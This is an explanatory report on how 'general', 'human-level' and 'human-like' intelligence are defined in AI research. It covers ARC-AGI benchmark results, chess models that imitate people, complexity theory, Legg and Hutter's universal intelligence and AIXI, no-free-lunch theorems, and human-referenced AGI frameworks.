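# General intelligence and human-like intelligence: definitions, complexity arguments, and whether humans are general

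## What do "general", "human-level" and "human-like" mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the capacity to succeed at many kinds of task. Researchers disagree about how many kinds, and about whether to use people as the standard. Some define it as success across every task a computer could in principle carry out. Others ask whether a machine can do what people do, or learn what people learn. The choice matters because several mathematical arguments conclude that general AI is infeasible in practice, and a proof that uses one definition may not apply to another. It also affects the dispute over whether human minds are general at all, or only well suited to the tasks humans have needed to do.

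Whether an AI model counts as general, human-level or human-like can depend heavily on the definition, as one model's record in July 2026 shows. OpenAI announced that month that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a roughly fifty-year-old problem about networks of points joined by lines. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) states that every network without a bridge (a line whose removal would break a connected piece in two) has a list of closed loops such that every line lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, the loops around the six faces meet this condition, since every edge borders two faces. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 5,713-line computer-checked version of the proof that takes three classical theorems as given.

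The same model did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that most people can pick up in minutes. The games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what the pieces do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

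That figure measures efficiency against a human baseline, not the share of games solved. Under the formula in *Schema* (2026), a machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level earns a quarter of the credit for it, and later levels count for more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Part of the shortfall also came from the test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some of the difficulty may also have been visual. When researchers imitated five of the games in short strings of text for *DiG-bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The proof came from a different set-up, in which 64 subagents worked in parallel for just under an hour,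 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

The gap then closed within weeks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

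### Doing, learning and resembling

Judged by accomplishment, GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked above nearly everyone alive in July, at least in graph theory, but judged by how readily it picked up unfamiliar skills, it would have ranked below an ordinary tester. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the second standard in *ARC-AGI-3*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A third standard is likeness to people, and by that standard Sol would have seemed odd, since we expect a mathematician who settles a fifty-year-old conjecture to manage a simple puzzle game. GPT-6 Astra's later success at the games is weak evidence that it is human-like, because it needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level.

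*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks that count are the definition's scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" has the widest scope, because it means success across all computable environments.

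Being able to do a task is different from being able to learn it. A pocket calculator can multiply, though it never learned to and will never learn anything else. A newborn can do almost nothing but may become a surgeon. A claim that a system "can learn" also needs to specify from how many examples and in how much time, because a machine with enough time might solve many tasks by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation addresses this by defining efficiency relative to people.

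"Human-level" and "human-like" need separate definitions. A system is human-level on a stated range of tasks if its results are as good as those of a stated group of people, whatever method it uses. It is human-like if it behaves as people do, including their characteristic choices and errors. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made a related distinction some four decades ago when he wrote that the field had two goals: getting computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and using computers to simulate people to find out how people work. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote Simon's distinction with approval but write of "human(-like or -level)" AI as though it were a single target.

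An author who uses the term AGI could mean any of these. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and Goldfeder and colleagues note that Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it. Authors have since defined it in so many ways that the term means little unless a writer says whose definition they are using. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something else, a statistical factor that helps explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

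### Winning at chess and playing like a person

Human-level and human-like play are easy to tell apart in chess, because the best programs have long beaten everyone and websites store hundreds of millions of games between ordinary players. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often a program picked the move that the human had played, using about 500,000 positions from such games for each of nine bands of player strength.

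Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time. Chess sites commonly weaken Stockfish for amateurs by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, but this doesn't make it play like a weaker human. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. A Stockfish weakened to win half its games against club players is therefore human-level for that group but not human-like.

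Leela, a program whose neural network learns by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves. Maia uses the same kind of network but was trained on human games to predict the next human move, and it matched over 52%. Each version of Maia did best on players near the strength of those it had trained on. Maia was also the best at predicting blunders. Adding a search through future moves, which Leela relies on to play well, made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

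A match rate of 52% is better than it may sound, because players of equal strength often choose differently in the same position, and a position offers more than 30 legal moves on average. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia shares the human preference for captures and checks but, unlike people, avoids moving pieces backwards no more than Leela does. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design for both human-like play and winning play, and the training determined which it produced. Trained on human games, it matched 57.1% of human moves; built into Leela, it won tournaments against Stockfish.

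### What a computer can do in principle

Arguments that general AI is impossible or impractical use terms from computer science. The most basic is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It consists of an endless strip of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A problem is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer to every instance of it after finitely many steps. Sorting a list of names, for example, is computable. A Turing machine can work out anything an ordinary computer can, though slowly.

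Some well-defined problems are uncomputable. The standard example is determining from a program's text and input whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. Then a programmer could write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it would not. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist, however fast the computer.

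### What a computer can do in reasonable time

Most of the arguments about AI concern problems that a computer could solve given enough time. The important factor is how fast the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input.

| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
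| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Growth like n², or n raised to any other fixed power, is called polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is called exponential. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial, and intractable otherwise. This convention doesn't always match what is practical. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, while an exponential method can work well if n never exceeds 20.

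P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are tractable. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, do some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 39, 47 and 55 add up to exactly 100? Anyone can check that 14, 39 and 47 do, but finding them by brute force means trying up to 64 selections. With a hundred numbers, there are 2¹⁰⁰ selections.

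A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for solving it would yield a tractable method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists prove this by translating one problem into another. For instance, asking whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the adding-up question with the target set at half the total, so a fast method for the adding-up question would also solve the splitting problem. Both problems are NP-hard, so neither is tractable unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

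NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no tractable method handles every input unless P = NP, but the inputs that come up in practice may be far easier. For example, if none of the hundred numbers exceeds 1,000, their total is at most 100,000, and a program can keep a table of the totals it can reach as it takes in the numbers one by one. That takes about ten million steps, a fraction of a second. Showing that a problem is hard in the typical case requires specifying how often each kind of input occurs and then giving a further argument.

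Accepting an approximate answer can also make a hard problem tractable. For example, an algorithm can find, in polynomial time, a total that does not exceed the target and is within 1% of the largest such total. Other problems are hard even to approximate. In a network of people, finding the largest group who all know one another is NP-hard, and so is finding such a group at least a hundredth as large.

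### Learning from examples

Maia's preferences came from a learner, which here means a procedure that takes examples and returns a program for handling new cases. The examples are samples from a target distribution, which gives the probabilities of situations in the task and of the right or human responses to them. Maia's target distribution pairs the positions that arise on a chess site with the moves people make in them. If players of a certain strength capture a knight 60% of the time in some position and retreat 40% of the time, a program that names one move can predict their move correctly at most 60% of the time, by always naming the capture.

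Examples alone never determine what to do in a new case. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the last, and with 14 if the nth number is n² − n + 2. More examples don't solve the problem. Suppose a situation consists of ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible situations, and the right answer to each is yes or no. After a learner has seen the right answers for 1,000 of them, about 16.8 million rules still fit those answers. For any of the 24 remaining situations, exactly half of those rules give yes.

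When several patterns fit the same data, a learner's inductive bias, the assumptions built into it, leads it to prefer some over others. Goldfeder and colleagues write that better performance requires assumptions about the target distribution. For example, the chess network of Monroe and colleagues treats the 64 squares as its units and can adapt to how pieces move. It predicted human moves better than an earlier model with more than four times as many adjustable parameters. That bias suits chess, but there is no reason to expect it to help with spoken language.

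Learning also takes computation. Finding a good program can be intractable even if the program is short and quick to run. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, and most useful programs are far longer. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning to behave as humans do is intractable in this way, even if the learned program need only pick a human response somewhat more often than chance would.

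Their theorem holds only for the problem as stated. It could count against machines that copy human behaviour but not against machines that match human results by other means, as Stockfish does in chess. A broad enough definition of general intelligence might exclude people as well as machines. To assess such an argument, we therefore need to know which definition the proof uses and whether people satisfy it.

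## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to people?

The best-known definition that doesn't refer to people comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, picked out what they had in common and turned it into an equation. In words, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs, so the definition could not depend on particular senses, a language or a culture.

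### An equation for success everywhere

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that acts and gets observations and rewards in return. Each reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to get the largest total. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason animal trainers use food, which is that they can't assume every agent understands instructions. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may do better, and an agent that keeps count will find this out.

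The measure adds up an agent's results over every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which fixes the probability of each observation and reward given the history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
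- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all computable environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how far something can be compressed. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally somehow, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Under this weighting, an agent that follows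 the principle will do well on average.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, pressing a different button from last time gives a reward. The third is chess. The complexities and results are invented, and a real description of chess would take far more than ten bits.

| Environment | K | Weight | V for a chess specialist | V for a simple learner |
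|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternating pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Weighted total (Υ) | | | 0.038 | 0.325 |

The simple learner scores much higher, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. They don't know how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might do as well as people or better.

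The weighting also makes the measure's scope narrower than it sounds. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on performance in the simpler ones. An agent could therefore do very badly in most computable environments and still rank near the top.

### Why no physical system can reach the maximum

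No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order, stops at the first with a complexity of at least a million bits, and prints it. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it prints the string, so the string's complexity is at most a few thousand bits. This is a contradiction. (If the program for computing K were itself longer than a million bits, a larger target would produce the same contradiction.)

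We can still find upper limits on K, since a string's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it. Ruling out shorter programs is harder, because there is no general method for determining which of them will ever stop.

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler environments more weight, as in the equation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating hypotheses that conflict with what it observes. Before each action, it considers everything that might happen next under each remaining hypothesis, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the information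 to increase its later reward.

AIXI needs the uncomputable weights, so no computer can run it. If a Turing machine can simulate any physical process given enough time, no brain can run it either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls that assumption a widely accepted conjecture, and Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics contradicts it. AIXI also can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable.

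Finite programs can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for a version of the measure that gives later rewards less weight. The program looks up what AIXI would do for a fixed number of steps and then acts arbitrarily. With ten possible observations per step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no general method could fill it in. Legg and Hutter would still count an agent with such a table as highly intelligent, because they judge intelligence only by performance.

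Hutter also designed a computable variant, AIXItl, with limits on running time and program length. In the abstract of his 2000 paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he says it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. But it goes through all programs up to the length limit, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits. Genewein and colleagues say that approximations to AIXI improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

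### The ranking depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, meaning the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. But K appears in an exponent, so a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

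Suppose we replace the machine in the toy example. On the new one, a program that begins with 0 produces chess, and a program that begins with 1 runs the rest of the program on the old machine. Chess now has a complexity of 1, and the two button games go up to 3 and 4. The chess specialist scores 0.52 and the simple learner 0.16. This reverses their ranking, even though every old program needs only one extra bit to run on the new machine.

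Leike and Hutter show that the problem arises for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. For any chosen margin, some universal machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, so that following the rule scores within that margin of the maximum.

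The same method works against AIXI. An environment can be set up so that the first action of an AIXI built for a different machine leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with some other action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective, although Hutter himself invented AIXI.

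One reply is to insist on a simple, natural machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings can change with the machine, but expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The 2015 result doesn't refute this, since it relies on contrived machines that Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. We could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also might not exclude much, since one of the harmful machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs can imitate an ordinary one with about ten extra bits.

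Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that mixtures over all universal machines give exactly the same family of weightings as single machines.

The choice of machine matters much less for an agent that only predicts. A poor choice causes a limited number of extra errors, so with enough data the average error from this source goes to zero. An agent that acts may never get the data that would correct it, because it avoids whatever it wrongly expects to be disastrous. Leike and Hutter suggest forcing it to explore, but warn that it would have to take actions it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That seems sensible in practice, but someone still has to decide which sources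 are interesting.

### No free lunch

Another objection is that no learner can be good at everything. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved several results of this kind, some of them with William Macready, which are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

Let the inputs be the pairs of binary digits 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function labels each input 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. Suppose a learner has seen three labels, 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 1 for 10, and has to predict the label for 11. Only two functions fit these labels. "Or" gives 1 whenever at least one digit is 1, so it labels 11 as 1. "Exclusive or" gives 1 only when the digits differ, so it labels 11 as 0.

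There are eight sets of three labels the learner could see, and each fits two functions that disagree about the fourth input. Any prediction is right for exactly one function in each pair, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16. A learner that looks for patterns therefore averages 50%, and so does one that always predicts the opposite of what the first predicts.

The result depends on treating all 16 functions as equally likely. For larger inputs, this amounts to assuming a world with almost no patterns. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of its answers. There would be nothing to learn in such a world, so all learners would do equally badly.

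If simpler functions are more likely, the two predictions are no longer tied. Suppose the shortest program for "or" is two bits shorter than the one for "exclusive or". Weighting each function by 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program in bits, makes "or" four times as likely, so a learner that predicts 1 will be right 80% of the time. Legg and Hutter's measure also doesn't weight all environments equally, so they reject the claim that no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. They allow that another theorem might limit what computable agents can score, which they say would suggest that their definition is too broad.

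However, which function is simpler depends on the machine. On a machine with "exclusive or" built in, that function could have the shorter program, and preferring simple functions would then favour the opposite prediction. This preference helps only if the target distribution favours functions that are simple on the learner's machine. Whether real data are like this is an empirical question.

English text has a lot of structure. Random strings of letters and spaces need about 4.75 bits per character, but Legg and Hutter report that the best compression programs of 2007 compressed English to about 1.5, and that people, who can use their knowledge of the world, reach about 1. If all strings were equally likely, the chance that a page of 1,000 characters could be compressed to 1.5 bits per character would be less than one in 2³⁰⁰⁰.

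More recent work connects this to language models. Young cites Delétang and colleagues' argument that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, so a model that predicts well has found regularities that allow a shorter description. Young also describes an experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained several kinds of neural network on the output of a universal Turing machine. Transformers, the design behind most language models, predicted it best. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model on internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources.

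This is good evidence that the text people write is far from random and that current learners have an inductive bias that suits it. It is weaker evidence about environments in general. People wrote most of that text for other people to understand, so we would expect it to have patterns a reader can pick up.

Goldfeder and colleagues still use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a definition covering "literally anything computable" is not feasible. They also argue that if an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, for the reason they give. The energy argument seems to assume that the agent must prepare for every task in advance, but a learner can use its energy on the tasks it encounters.

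Their argument is more convincing as a case for specialised systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would begin with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving software would be much safer on a road, though much worse at nearly everything else. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, even if both have the same training data. AIXI is guaranteed an advantage only as the set of tests grows broader.

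### Intelligence as coping with shortage

In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed a definition that needs neither people nor a list of all environments. Legg and Hutter quote his definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". For example, an emergency doctor has to start treatment before the test results are back, without time to go through everything in the textbooks, and should handle the next similar case better.

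Wang's definition classifies systems very differently from Legg and Hutter's. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it never has to cope with a shortage. The giant table of AIXI's actions doesn't adapt. On a straightforward reading of Wang's definition, neither is intelligent, while people, rats and many modest programs are.

Legg and Hutter think that a condition about resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need a condition about them. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. The rat example doesn't seem to apply to Wang's definition, which doesn't adjust intelligence for brain size. But they do disagree with Wang about unlimited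 computers, since his definition would exclude a machine that succeeded at everything by brute force.

The disagreement affects how much computational complexity matters. Legg and Hutter also reject Warren D. Smith's proposal to test agents only on problems in P, arguing that an agent that could solve some hard problems in NP as well would surely be more intelligent. Their measure therefore includes environments in which full reward requires solving NP-hard problems. If P ≠ NP, no agent with a tractable method can earn full reward in all of them. This limits how close a practical agent can come to the maximum, but doesn't prevent it from scoring well. Wang's definition doesn't require the best possible answer, so an agent that makes a reasonable guess in the time available can satisfy it. But the definition, as quoted, provides no scale. A heating controller that learns a family's routine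 adapts with little knowledge and a tiny processor, and the definition gives no way to compare it with the doctor.

### From a definition to a test

Defining intelligence without reference to people has two advantages. Nobody has to decide whose performance on which tasks to use as the standard, and the scale doesn't stop at human ability, so a machine that behaves nothing like a person could rank above everyone. But Υ is uncomputable, so a practical test has to use something else.

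The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, was the closest thing to a working test that Legg and Hutter found. It replaces K with a computable measure that includes a program's running time as well as its length. The questions look like those in an IQ test, such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m), but each has a calculated complexity. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than any other, so the choice of machine matters less. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. However, the test covers only sequence completion, and an agent that is good at this may be bad at choosing actions.

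Legg and Hutter's later work defines AGI with reference to people. In a 2026 paper with Genewein and colleagues, they use the term to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and keep universal intelligence as theoretical background. For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest restricting it to tasks "of current and future human interest", but warn that a strict restriction of this kind would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI optimal.

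## What does a definition commit itself to when it takes people as the measure?

Most definitions of AGI now use people as the standard, but "as good as people" doesn't specify which people, at which tasks, or whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. It also doesn't specify whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Authors settle these points so differently that some think AGI had arrived by February 2026, while a leading model scored little more than half marks on a test from a few months earlier.

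Definitions use people as the measure mainly because people are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". A test also needs a finite scope. Nobody can examine a system in every computable environment, as Legg and Hutter's measure would require, but we can give a machine and a few hundred people the same questions. We also need human results to tell whether a model's score, such as 60% on an unfamiliar set of puzzles, is good.

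### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system qualifies by doing the work, however slowly it learned to. The definition doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical workers or the best specialists. A program that translates better than most professionals but worse than the top tenth would count as outperforming humans at translation only on the first reading.

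"Most" work is also ambiguous, because we could count jobs, hours or wages. By any of these measures, a system could be very bad at nearly half of all work and still qualify. The phrase doesn't exclude physical work, so roofing and nursing count as well as accountancy.

If value means price, what the definition requires also changes over time. Suppose AI takes over just over half of today's work, measured by wages, and the price of that work falls almost to zero. The rest would then make up nearly all economically valuable work, and the same AI would no longer outperform humans at most of it. Fixing the list of work as of a particular year would avoid this, but the definition doesn't specify a year.

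OpenAI now seems to give the term AGI less emphasis. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that spring are increasingly about the present. In those principles, titled *Our principles*, OpenAI still mentions AGI, saying it expects to need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on safety.

### Scoring against the median person

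Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale in 2023, by analogy with the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They rate systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and of generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

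A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Morris and colleagues rated the AI systems of about 2024 as "Emerging AGI", which is below Competent. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a narrow Virtuoso system.

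The phrase "skilled adults" makes this scale more demanding than it may look. Most adults can't play the piano, so the standard for piano playing depends on whether the comparison group is all adults or only pianists. If the comparison group for each task is the people who have learned it, a Competent AGI would play like a typical pianist, translate like a typical translator and program like a typical programmer, a combination of skills that no single person has.

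The scale rates what a system achieves, not how, so it measures whether AI is human-level rather than human-like. Physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to classifying systems as simply narrow or general. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered.

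Google DeepMind published a more detailed framework in March 2026, with Morris and Legg among its authors. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

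Every task now uses the same comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. For each faculty, the examiners work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues think a system that falls below the median on just one faculty, such as memory, is likely to struggle in some real situations, even if its reasoning is excellent.

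Most people would also fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But scores on mental tests are correlated, and if they followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, one person in eleven would be. A machine that scores above the median on all ten is therefore more evenly capable than most people in the sample. Under the same assumptions, only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, a profile that Burnell and colleagues describe as matching almost anyone in the sample.

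Each faculty's score combines results from many tasks, so it can still hide a weakness in some of them. A system that is bad at counting objects but good at recognising them might have an acceptable score for perception. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems and say that good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still largely missing.

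### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, at least implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt such tests for machines, give ten areas equal weight, and count a total score of 100% as AGI.

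| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means neither could keep what it learned from recent experience. A person can meet a new colleague on Monday and remember on Friday that she dislikes phone calls. The definition is mostly about what a system can do, but this area requires a kind of learning.

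The total is an average, so it can be high despite such a failure. A system with full marks in nine areas and no ability to store memories would score 90%, although a person with the same deficit would need constant care. The system still wouldn't count as AGI, because that requires 100%, and a shortfall in any one area rules it out.

Real adults might not score 100% either. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing figures) in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated people know one of these, but few know all three. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that educated individuals frequently have, rather than their combined knowledge, but a list of things that many people know can still include more than any one of them knows.

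The framework leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory predates the debate over AI, but the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines are newer choices. It also finds the definition unclear about whether a system that performs only when prompted passes.

### Learning as efficiently as people

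François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it any better at handling something new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning and could probably learn many other things. A chess program may instead have got its skill from its programmers or from millions of practice games.

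Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differed from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

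To compare machines with people fairly, Chollet tried to build the tests on knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early. The games described in *ARC-AGI-3* assume that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games use no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". This is fair to people, but it also makes the human starting point part of the test. A learner with a different inductive bias could excel in other environments but do badly in these games.

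Chollet describes the target as "human-like" general intelligence. It is closer to human-level as this report uses the terms, because a solver gets no credit for making human mistakes or thinking the way people do.

In the early tests, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer a rule and apply it to a new grid. People took about 30 seconds per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute-force search. In the 2024 competition, a system that kept training during the test reached 53.5%. The winners of the 2025 competition reached 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

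Developers may have been able to raise scores even on these tests by training models on similar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, and suspects that some models were trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. This was one reason it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones.

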